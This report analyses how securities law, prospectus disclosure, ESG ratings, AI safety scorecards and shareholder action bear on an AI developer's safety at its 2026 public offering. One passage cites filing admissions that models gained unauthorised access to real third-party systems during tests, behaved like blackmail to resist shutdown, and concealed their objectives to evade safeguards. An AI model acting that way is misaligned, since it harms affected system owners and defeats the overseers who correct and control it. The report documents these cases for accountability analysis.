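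Anthropic says the stockholder override is deliberate. In its 2023 account, it describes the override as a failsafe against trustees who act badly and calls the Trust a modest experiment. This argument is reasonable, because a group of five people who select their own members can make mistakes that nobody outside could otherwise correct. According to Fortune, Fried favours Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's and identifies investors' power to terminate the Trust as a key difference. Anthropic's argument explains why an override exists, but investors can't learn from it how high the threshold is.

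OpenAI's experience also suggests that an override clause matters less than critics think. Its investors had no legal power to remove the nonprofit's directors in 2023, but with the staff's help they got three of them to leave the board within days.

### The founders' votes

In 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a structure that would give its seven founders voting control in most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The shareholders evidently agreed, giving up some of their own influence, because the structure took effect with the share sale that closed on 20 November. Under earlier charters, some decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director whom preferred investors elected. Those investors still elected a director in October, but after the sale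 the seat became one of three filled by a general shareholder vote.

The founders control that vote through a jointly owned company that holds one share of Class F stock. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. Issuing more stock does not dilute it. The public's Class A shares carry the other 49.9%, while Amazon, Google and the chip companies hold non-voting Class N shares.

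Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public could still have a say. The founders' share disappears once there have been fewer than three of them at the company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

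Together, the founders and the Trust can elect every director. They can check each other to some extent, since the founders cannot fill the Trust's four seats alone. But the two are not fully separate. Because the Trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Zinner adds that the trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee. Amodei therefore learns in advance who will join a body meant to be independent of her, though the notice does not give the committee a veto.

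Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their control makes the company safer only if they have better judgement than the investors, and the shareholders who approved the structure had no safety test to determine whose judgement was better.

Investors had financial reasons to accept shares with weak votes. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that US technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after going public, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control causes higher returns, because strong companies may find it easier to impose such terms. But an investor who refused to buy shares with weak votes would have missed many of the best performers.

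### The power to refuse or punish

Microsoft's success in 2023 shows that an investor can exert great pressure without a vote, but it would be hard to repeat on a safety issue. Most of the staff wanted what Microsoft wanted. If an investor asked for a slower release and executives and employees objected, offering them jobs would not threaten the company, because few would accept.

SoftBank's condition would be easier to adapt to safety. OpenAI agreed that it could lose half of a $40 billion round if it missed a deadline, so developers will sometimes accept severe penalties. No investor in these disputes is known to have asked for a similar clause tied to a safety test. Investors had enough power to obtain other conditions, so they seem not to have wanted this one.

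Some of Anthropic's investors have since given up part of their leverage. Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion of financing, subject to conditions. In November it bought about $10 billion of shares, which turned half of that commitment into cash that Anthropic could spend without meeting those conditions. The chip company AMD similarly paid $2.5 billion that had depended on the delivery and deployment of its chips. Suppliers still have contractual rights over later payments and unpaid rent, though Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

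Public shareholders can sell their shares, but Anthropic keeps the money it has already raised, because the buyer pays the seller. A lower share price would still hurt the company by making employees' shares less valuable and new capital more expensive, though it needs little new capital for now. The roughly $117 billion it kept from the November sale plus Mowshowitz's estimate of its earlier cash comes to about $248 billion, while about $71 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026.

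Anthropic's total commitments, however, are roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. If its revenue doesn't grow fast enough to cover them, it will have to raise more money from investors or lenders, who could then require safety evidence as a condition.

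## What a share prospectus proves: the Anthropic filing of 2026

People who buy shares in a public offering get a prospectus, and US law gives them a remedy if it misleads them, but they can't negotiate for warranties or incident logs. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 as the main part of a filing called a Form S-1, amended it twice, and priced its shares on 18 November. A safety claim in a prospectus ought to be more reliable than the same claim in a blog post, but how much more depends on the kind of claim.

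### How the law makes a false statement costly

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reviews the filing first. Its staff check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require and send written comments where the text is unclear or incomplete, but they don't test models. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, almost five months before the public saw a version. Anthropic had to state on the cover that the SEC had not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The SEC waits at least 20 business days after a filing takes effect before publishing its comments, so investors bought the shares without knowing whether the staff had questioned any safety claim.

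Most of the legal pressure comes from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Buyers can sue if the filing, on the day it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would weigh it in deciding whether to buy. Buyers don't have to prove intent to deceive, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake.

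But as with a warranty, the remedy covers only financial loss. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If they were worth $60 when a shareholder sued, the claim would be for at most $23 a share, and Anthropic could reduce it by showing that something other than the misstatement caused part of the fall. Buyers must also trace their shares to the offering, which is difficult once older shares trade alongside the new ones, and they lose the right to sue after three years.

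Many safety claims are opinions, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 on when a company is liable for those. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, if the sentence includes a false statement of fact, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that calls its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, "we believe our safeguards are effective" could mislead investors if nobody had tested the safeguards.

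A company's forecasts have less legal protection in its initial public offering than they do later. Since 1995, a safe harbour has shielded many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from it. Courts may still decide that, given specific warnings, investors could not reasonably rely on an optimistic forecast. A company going public therefore has good reason to make few promises and include many warnings.

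### Whether banks can act as gatekeepers for AI safety

Directors and underwriting banks can also be liable under Section 11, but unlike the company they have a due diligence defence if they can show that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the filing. In a 1968 case about BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, a federal court ruled that underwriters had to make some attempt to verify management's answers. For accounts that an auditor has certified, banks need only show that they had no reasonable ground for doubt.

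The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out in 1986 when it makes sense to hold gatekeepers liable. Ordinary penalties must be too weak to deter serious misconduct, and the gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to prevent it. They must also be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for a more lenient gatekeeper. John Coffee, also a legal scholar, emphasised reputation, since an auditor with hundreds of clients has little reason to risk its good name for one client's fee. He argued that this restraint had weakened before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, because auditors were earning large consulting fees from their clients and faced less risk of being sued.

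A company would struggle to sell this many shares without banks, which gives them power over the offering, but their incentives to use that power are mixed. The public offering raised about $81.3 billion, so a 1% fee would have been worth $813 million, and underwriters normally earn nothing if the sale fails. A bank that demanded a long safety investigation might also lose the client's next offering to a competitor.

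The bigger problem is that the banks are poorly placed to judge whether the remaining risk is low. Their lawyers can compare a prospectus with board minutes, incident logs and test reports, and could find, for example, that a company had disclosed four incidents when its log contained five. But AI safety has no established profession like auditing whose certificate the banks could rely on. In principle, a developer could name an outside evaluator in the prospectus as the expert behind a safety section. The evaluator would then share liability for that section, which a small nonprofit would have good reason to refuse.

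### Facts and possibilities in Anthropic's filing

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 for Meta.

The length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger, though. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 with a prospectus of more than 250 pages, 38 of them on risk factors. It used less space than Anthropic, although it also launches rockets and so had more kinds of accident to describe. The difference probably reflects Anthropic's habits of disclosure and its lawyers' caution, and investors can't tell from it which company has better safeguards. OpenAI's prospectus would make a closer comparison.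 Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell were working on OpenAI's listing.

In the warning that drew most attention, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The wording matters legally because Anthropic asserts only that some people have raised concerns, so a shareholder would have to show that they had not in order to prove the statement false.

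Other passages commit Anthropic to facts about its own models:

- Four of them gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations.
- Some have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down.
- The most capable ones have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to build chemical or biological weapons.
- They have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

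These admissions are useful to investors because Anthropic would be liable if they were materially wrong. They are also against its interest, so it had little reason to exaggerate them. The reassuring statements need more care. Mills reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the four models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. That could be true even if the search was superficial, so an investor needs to know how thorough it was.

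Most of the remaining warnings describe what may happen. Anthropic's models could improve faster than its safety measures, its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline", and autonomous systems could cause harm at scale. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) highlights a passage about how flaws in one generation of Claude could pass into the next and compound in ways that are hard to detect. These risks are all plausible, but the warnings contain no probabilities that an investor could check.

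A broad warning protects the company because it is hard to prove wrong. Anthropic can point to the warning if a catastrophe happens, and the warning is still true if none does, since it said only that one could. A developer with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster could print the same paragraph as a developer with a one in 100 chance. Lawyers also have good reason to add risks, because leaving one out could lose a lawsuit and including it does almost no harm. Finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

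The protection weakens when the danger has already occurred. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC found that it had described cyberattacks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions. Such cases help explain why Anthropic discloses past circumvention as well as the future risk, stating that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

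Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research told Ortutay that this transparency is one of the great strengths of US capital markets. He has a point, since few private investors would have received so many admissions in writing. But the disclosure rules serve people who buy the shares, and Chakravorti argues that AI needs a second prospectus for everyone else.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic also used safety to sell the shares. In a letter to investors, its founders called the company "deeply values-driven" and said they started it largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers. Courts often treat such language as puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A shareholder would have trouble proving that a company wasn't values-driven, but could disprove a claim that it had tested every model before release by finding one it hadn't tested.

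The filing does include better evidence of commitment. Anthropic refused to allow the US government every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. Court records confirm the dispute, and a company that cared only about sales would have been less likely to accept the consequences. This supports Anthropic's claim that it will enforce some limits on use, but it has little bearing on whether a model might evade its safeguards.

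Investors may not welcome a firm stance on safety. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic listed its own safety positions as a financial risk, warning of "political backlash" and disproportionate regulation.

### A safety threshold met on expectation

The amendments contained information that investors might otherwise have learned later. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the baseline pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

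Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph:

| Date in 2026 | On noticing acceleration | On the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards | No current model designated as exceeding it |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 10 November | The admission remains | Anthropic has met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

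Within 15 days, Anthropic had admitted what it had earlier described as a possibility and decided to do what it had earlier only forecast. Zinner found no separate announcement of that decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law may therefore have led the company to disclose it early, since an outdated account in the filing would have exposed it to lawsuits. METR's reviews of the same subject, which appeared on 5 November, could also have influenced the timing.

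In the determination, Anthropic reports a danger and advertises a commercial success in the same sentence. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals without it. The determination is therefore weaker evidence of candour than the admission that safeguards have failed.

The determination is also largely an opinion. Under the Omnicare rule, shareholders would have to show that Anthropic didn't believe it or had left out facts that undermined its basis. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Investors therefore know that the company has reached a conclusion but can't reproduce its reasoning.

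If the threshold is met, Anthropic plans under the framework to record critical development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and assess alignment systematically. It does not commit to following its stricter industry-wide recommendations on its own, so an investor would be wrong to expect the threshold to trigger an automatic halt.

### The public disagreement of September 2026

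Investors can judge how candid the filing is by comparing it with what Anthropic's staff said seven weeks before it became public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned and warned that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct. According to the website The State of AI, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

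Compared with these statements, "concerns have been raised" is a very mild description of the views of the company's own leaders. There are legitimate reasons for the difference, since Hubinger's estimate was personal, no auditor could check it, and investors could already read it. Companies also don't normally publish every employee's forecast. These reasons apply less to the absence of a plan, which is closer to a fact about the business. Mowshowitz found that the filing mostly treats alignment problems as prosaic and downplays the danger "quite a lot", which is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's account.

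The filing is still more candid than a typical sales document. A company trying to hide the problem wouldn't tell investors that its models conceal their objectives. Anthropic seems to have been fairly open about what its models have done and much more guarded about how likely its staff think a catastrophe is. Legal liability may have contributed to both, since it gives a company reason to disclose incidents that a court could later establish and to avoid estimates that a plaintiff could quote.

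### How regulators and shareholders have proved claims false

"AI washing" means exaggerating how a company uses AI or what its AI can do. The SEC's AI-washing cases are mostly about whether a product worked as described, so the closest precedents for false safety claims come from older industries.

| Company | Claim | What contradicted it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | It used clients' data in its AI-driven investing | Its own admission to SEC examiners that it had not | $225,000 penalty, 2024 |
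| Presto Automation, a restaurant supplier | Its voice AI removed the need for human order-taking | Workers had to intervene in most orders | SEC order without a penalty, 2025 |
| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed purchases automatically | Prosecutors say contractors made them by hand and the true automation rate was effectively zero | Civil and criminal charges against the founder, 2025, after raising over $42 million |
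| Boeing | The 737 MAX was safe after its first fatal crash | An internal review had found a continuing safety problem in its flight-control software | $200 million penalty, 2022 |
| Massey Energy, a mining company | It had a strong safety record | A 2010 explosion killed 29 miners, and investigators found hazards missing from the official records | $265 million settlement with shareholders, 2014 |

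In the AI cases, investigators could check a claim against a simple fact, such as who had placed an order, without having to estimate a small probability. The penalties would also be tiny for a frontier developer.

Boeing's case is more relevant, because the company's claim was about the safety of a complex system. The SEC could show that Boeing had reassured the public while its own reviewers had identified a problem, without having to calculate the probability of another crash. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a prospectus that praises a safeguard after it has failed an internal test. Shareholders would need the test report, which they would probably obtain only through a whistleblower, an investigation or a lawsuit that had survived its early stages.

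Some safety suits are dismissed before that point. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a shareholder claim that Tesla had overstated the safety and capabilities of its driver-assistance systems, partly because many of the statements were about future plans. Liability can also discourage record-keeping. If staff write down fewer doubts, both plaintiffs and the developer's own safety committee have less evidence to work with.

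### What the share price reveals about safety

Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million shares at $83, 6% above the top of the range. The shares rose further on 19 November, their first day of trading.

The strong demand doesn't show that investors had examined the safety claims and found them convincing, because many other things affected the price. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first amendment also revealed quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion. The threshold determination appeared in the same document as the price range, so there is no earlier range for comparison. First-day gains are also normal, averaging about 19% for US offerings since 1980 by Ritter's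 count, because banks tend to set the price below what the market will pay.

Even investors who had studied safety carefully might hardly have changed their bids. A 1% chance of an accident that made the shares worthless would reduce the value of an $83 share by about 83 cents, and the original price range was $8 wide. The price also leaves out most of the harm to third parties. The risk of human extinction would affect the price even less, because a buyer who put that risk at 10% would have no reason to prefer another company's shares, which extinction would also make worthless.

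## ESG ratings and shareholder votes

A fund that owns shares in several thousand companies cannot study every prospectus, so many funds buy ESG ratings, which are scores of a company's environmental, social and governance conduct. Shareholders can also press a listed company's managers in private and vote at its annual meeting. Ratings, private pressure and votes all depend mostly on what the company publishes.

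### How a rating agency produces a score

A rating agency collects company reports, public records and news, and some agencies send questionnaires. It chooses indicators, converts each into a number and gives each a weight. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a company's result on one indicator and each w is that indicator's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose an agency rates an AI developer on its published safety policy (weight 0.2, result 80), its board's oversight (weight 0.3, result 70) and its record of incidents (weight 0.5). The final score depends heavily on how the agency fills in the incident record:

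| Incident record | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence supports a result of 40 | 16 + 21 + 20 | 57 |
| The company reports a 90 and the agency accepts it | 16 + 21 + 45 | 82 |
| Missing, and the agency enters zero | 16 + 21 + 0 | 37 |
| Missing, and the agency rescales the other weights | (16 + 21) ÷ 0.5 | 74 |

If the agency leaves out undisclosed items and rescales the score, the developer gains 17 points by hiding a mediocre record. If the agency counts those items as zero, a careful developer with a good reason for secrecy scores lower than a careless one that publishes its failures.

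MSCI, one of the largest ESG rating agencies, describes its rating as a measure of how well a company manages financially relevant risks, so harm to outsiders counts mainly if it is likely to cost the company money.

### Why agencies disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement, and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Agreement was lowest on governance, at 0.30. Credit ratings from different agencies have correlations as high as 0.99.

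To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated the weight each agency gave to each category. A weighted sum reproduced the ratings well, explaining between 79% and 99% of their variation. They then divided the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement** accounted for 56%. Agencies assessed the same category with different indicators, such as staff turnover or the number of lawsuits for labour practices.
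- **Scope** accounted for 38%. One agency might include lobbying while another left it out.
- **Weights** accounted for only 6%.

Investors can't remove most of the disagreement between ESG ratings by applying their own weights. Agencies differed even on facts that anyone could look up, such as whether the same person was both chairman and chief executive, where their scores had a correlation of only 0.59. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a company that did well in one of an agency's categories tended to do well in its others. None of the 64 categories was about AI, and only four of the six agencies covered the closest one, privacy and IT.

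ESG ratings can be informative even when the agencies disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found a signal in the ratings, especially in their relationship with stock returns. They opposed standardising the ratings, because companies could learn to manipulate a fixed measure. George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon found that the average of several ratings predicted later ESG news about a company, though less well when the agencies disagreed.

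Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared ESG-labelled US funds with other funds from the same managers between 2010 and 2018, and found that the companies in the ESG funds had worse records of complying with labour and environmental law. These companies' ESG scores rose with the amount they voluntarily disclosed, but not with better compliance or lower carbon emissions. Dane Christensen, Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found that rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, presumably because the agencies had more material to interpret differently.

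### Three scorecards for AI developers

Nonprofits and universities have built scorecards that specifically rate AI developers. Investors can use them for free, and they are much more relevant to developers' safety practices than a general ESG rating.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts. The experts graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

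Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's grades ranged from a B+ for sharing information to a D+ for existential safety, meaning its preparation for extreme risks from future AI. An investor who reads only the overall grade would miss this gap.

The averaging also hides changes, because a company that falls by a whole letter in one area falls by only a sixth of a letter overall. The experts criticised Anthropic for dropping, in February 2026, its promise to pause unilaterally, but its overall grade stayed at C+.

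Some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators measure cooperation or opinion instead of safety. A company can score higher by answering the institute's survey, as five of the nine did, or by endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its evidence includes outside benchmark tests of released models, but for most safety practices it relies on what companies report.

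SaferAI, a French nonprofit, examines only the text of safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for SaferAI, scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four equally weighted parts. The criteria come from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

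| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Median of twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Anthropic's lead depends on how the four parts of the score are weighted. If identifying risks and analysing risks each counted for 30% and the other two parts for 20% each, OpenAI would lead by 32.6% to 32.1%. A gap of one point therefore shouldn't matter much to an investor.

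The scores on individual criteria are more useful than the total. For example, none of the twelve companies had committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic scored 75% on external audit for promising a roughly annual review, although it limited that review to whether it had followed its own procedures. Stelling and colleagues say they score only whether a commitment exists, not whether it is well designed or whether the company keeps it. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card despite its commitment to share evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

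In October 2024, SaferAI cut Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because a new version of Anthropic's framework had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with vaguer descriptions. Anthropic's 2025 result was lower again, but some of that drop may be due to a change in SaferAI's method rather than Anthropic's conduct. SaferAI's first assessment covered all public documents, including research papers, and the later ones covered only the framework. The 34% score is for the May 2025 version of the framework, which still contained the promise to pause.

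The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they had published information for 100 indicators, which cover topics including training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, but the researchers had changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

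The effort a company puts into reporting also affects its score. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. The researchers had to compile reports for six companies, including Anthropic, whose score fell five points to 46.

| Scorecard | Anthropic's result | Rank | What the scorers could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) | 1st of 9 | Public documents, survey answers, news and benchmark tests of released models |
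| Stelling and colleagues | 34% | 1st of 12 | The text of the safety framework |
| Wan and colleagues | 46 out of 100 | 4th of 13 | Public information about one flagship model and the company's practices |

With the first result converted to a percentage, Anthropic's three scores are 62, 34 and 46. These numbers aren't comparable, because each group of scorers set its own standard for full marks. The ranks are a little more informative, but they don't show that the leading company is safe enough.

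The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence when it assessed safety frameworks, so the first places that both gave Anthropic do not independently confirm each other. The two sometimes disagreed where they looked at different things, which Berg and colleagues would call a difference of scope. For example, SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments, while the institute's experts placed Google DeepMind well ahead.

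None of the scorers inspected internal logs or tested a model with its safeguards switched off. Their scorecards are most useful for finding missing commitments and weakened policies, which an investor can raise with the company.

### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders usually begin with engagement, meaning private meetings and letters asking managers to change something. If that fails, a shareholder in a US company can submit a proposal for a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are only requests, so the board can ignore even one that wins a majority. Companies sometimes agree to part of a request if the shareholder withdraws the proposal, so votes show only some of the effect of shareholder pressure.

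Proposals about AI became common in late 2023:

| Company and meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI | About 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 18% |
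| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains data to train AI | 36% |

None of these five proposals called for evidence that a safeguard against catastrophic misuse worked. If all five had passed and the boards had complied, the companies would have written four more reports for shareholders and formed one more committee.

The results at Meta and Alphabet understate support among outside shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about 51% at Alphabet. If the founders hold a share *f* of the votes and oppose a proposal that receives a share *s*, its support among outside shareholders is *s* ÷ (1 − *f*). This gives about 43% at Meta and 36% at Alphabet. The true figures are probably higher, because some outside shareholders didn't vote. Microsoft has no such founder control, so its result needs no adjustment,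 and the misinformation proposal was about twice as popular with Meta's outside shareholders as with Microsoft's.

Founder control can also keep a subject off the ballot. Under SEC rules adopted in 2020, a company can exclude a proposal that shareholders have recently voted on three or more times if it received less than 25% support in the latest vote. At Meta, a proposal that Zuckerberg opposes needs about 64% of all other votes to reach 25%. At Anthropic, where the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, a proposal they oppose would need just over half of the public's votes.

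The same rules require a shareholder to have owned $25,000 of stock for a year, or smaller amounts for longer. Someone who bought Anthropic shares in the November 2026 offering could not submit a proposal until late 2027.

### Large investors, proxy advisers and the SEC

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. In 2023 it published its expectations that boards understand and take responsibility for how their companies use AI, and that companies be transparent about that use and manage AI's risks. The fund publishes its votes five days before each shareholder meeting. In early 2024 it backed a proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines, which received 37.5% of the vote.

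Few of the largest American fund managers vote this way. BlackRock supported about 4% of environmental and social proposals worldwide in the year to June 2024, and Vanguard supported none in the United States. Both argued that many proposals were too prescriptive or did not concern material risks.

Many smaller investors rely on proxy advisers, firms that research proposals and recommend how to vote. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest, reportedly recommended voting for the Apple proposal. Its main competitor, Glass Lewis, introduced a policy for 2025 under which it may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders. The policy applies only after the harm has occurred, and covers harm to the public only if shareholders also lose money. Glass Lewis has also announced that it will stop offering a standard set of recommendations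 in 2027, leaving its clients to choose their own policies.

US authorities have made shareholder proposals harder to bring. In February 2025 the SEC's staff withdrew guidance that had helped shareholders raise broad social issues, so a proposal now needs a closer connection to the company. In November 2025 the staff announced that, for meetings held up to September 2026, they would stop ruling on most disputes over whether a company could exclude a proposal. A company could exclude one by stating that it had a reasonable basis, and a shareholder who disagreed would have to sue. A 2025 Texas law lets some listed companies accept proposals only from shareholders with at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes.

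These changes probably matter most for new subjects such as catastrophic AI risk. A first proposal rarely wins many votes, but it obliges the board to respond publicly. If the company can exclude the proposal, shareholders lose that response too.

### Does engagement work?

The best-known evidence is *Active Ownership* (2015), in which Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li analysed a large asset manager's records of 2,152 engagements with 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009. The manager judged 18% of the engagements successful, usually after two or three attempts and about a year and a half. In the year after an engagement began, the companies' shares beat those of similar-sized companies by 2.3 percentage points on average. The gain was 7.1 points for successful engagements, with no clear effect for unsuccessful ones.

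The study is encouraging, but it wasn't an experiment. The asset manager chose which companies to approach and decided what counted as success. Well-run companies may have been more willing to agree and more likely to prosper anyway. The researchers compared the approached companies with similar ones, but they couldn't rule out unobserved differences.

Later research casts more doubt on whether investors change companies' conduct. Davidson Heath and colleagues (2023) studied funds that invest according to social criteria, using outside measures of company behaviour such as pollution and workplace safety. The funds picked companies that already behaved better, but the companies didn't improve noticeably after the funds invested. This doesn't directly contradict Dimson and his colleagues, because most of those funds engaged less intensively than the asset manager Dimson's team studied.

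It is hard to tell how much shareholders contributed to a company's change in policy, as Amazon's facial recognition software shows. In 2019 about 2% of votes supported a proposal to stop selling the software to governments unless the board found that it did not threaten civil rights, and about 28% supported a report on its risks. In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of the software. Shareholders had been asking for limits for two years, but the decision came during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, which probably influenced it much more.

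### Does divestment work?

Investors can also refuse to own a company's shares. If enough of them do so, the price falls and the company has to offer a higher return to raise money, so its cost of capital rises. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen argued in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that this effect is tiny, because other investors buy the shares and need only a little extra return for holding more of them. A simplified version of their model gives the increase as approximately:

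P × d × (1 − ρ²) × q ÷ (1 − q)

Berk and van Binsbergen estimated how much companies' cost of capital rises when some investors refuse to buy their shares. The estimate depends on the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, the targeted companies' share of the market, the correlation between their returns and the rest of the market's, and the share of wealth held by investors who refuse to buy. With about 2% of wealth taking part, the estimated effect was less than one hundredth of a percentage point. Raising the cost of capital by a full percentage point would require the participation of investors who hold more than 80% of all investors' wealth.

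Suppose investors with a tenth of all wealth boycotted a frontier developer that made up 2% of the market, with P at 5% and ρ at 0.7. The formula gives an increase of about 0.006 percentage points in the developer's cost of capital. On $10 billion of new capital, the developer would pay less than $600,000 extra a year, which is far too little to change its safety practices.

In the model, other investors readily buy what the boycotters sell, but some evidence suggests that they don't. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies had returned roughly three percentage points a year more than comparable shares, as one would expect if many funds avoided them. Other researchers attribute most of that gap to the companies' high profitability. Even if a boycott had a larger effect, it might not improve safety, because a developer short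 of money could cut its safety research before its spending on new models.

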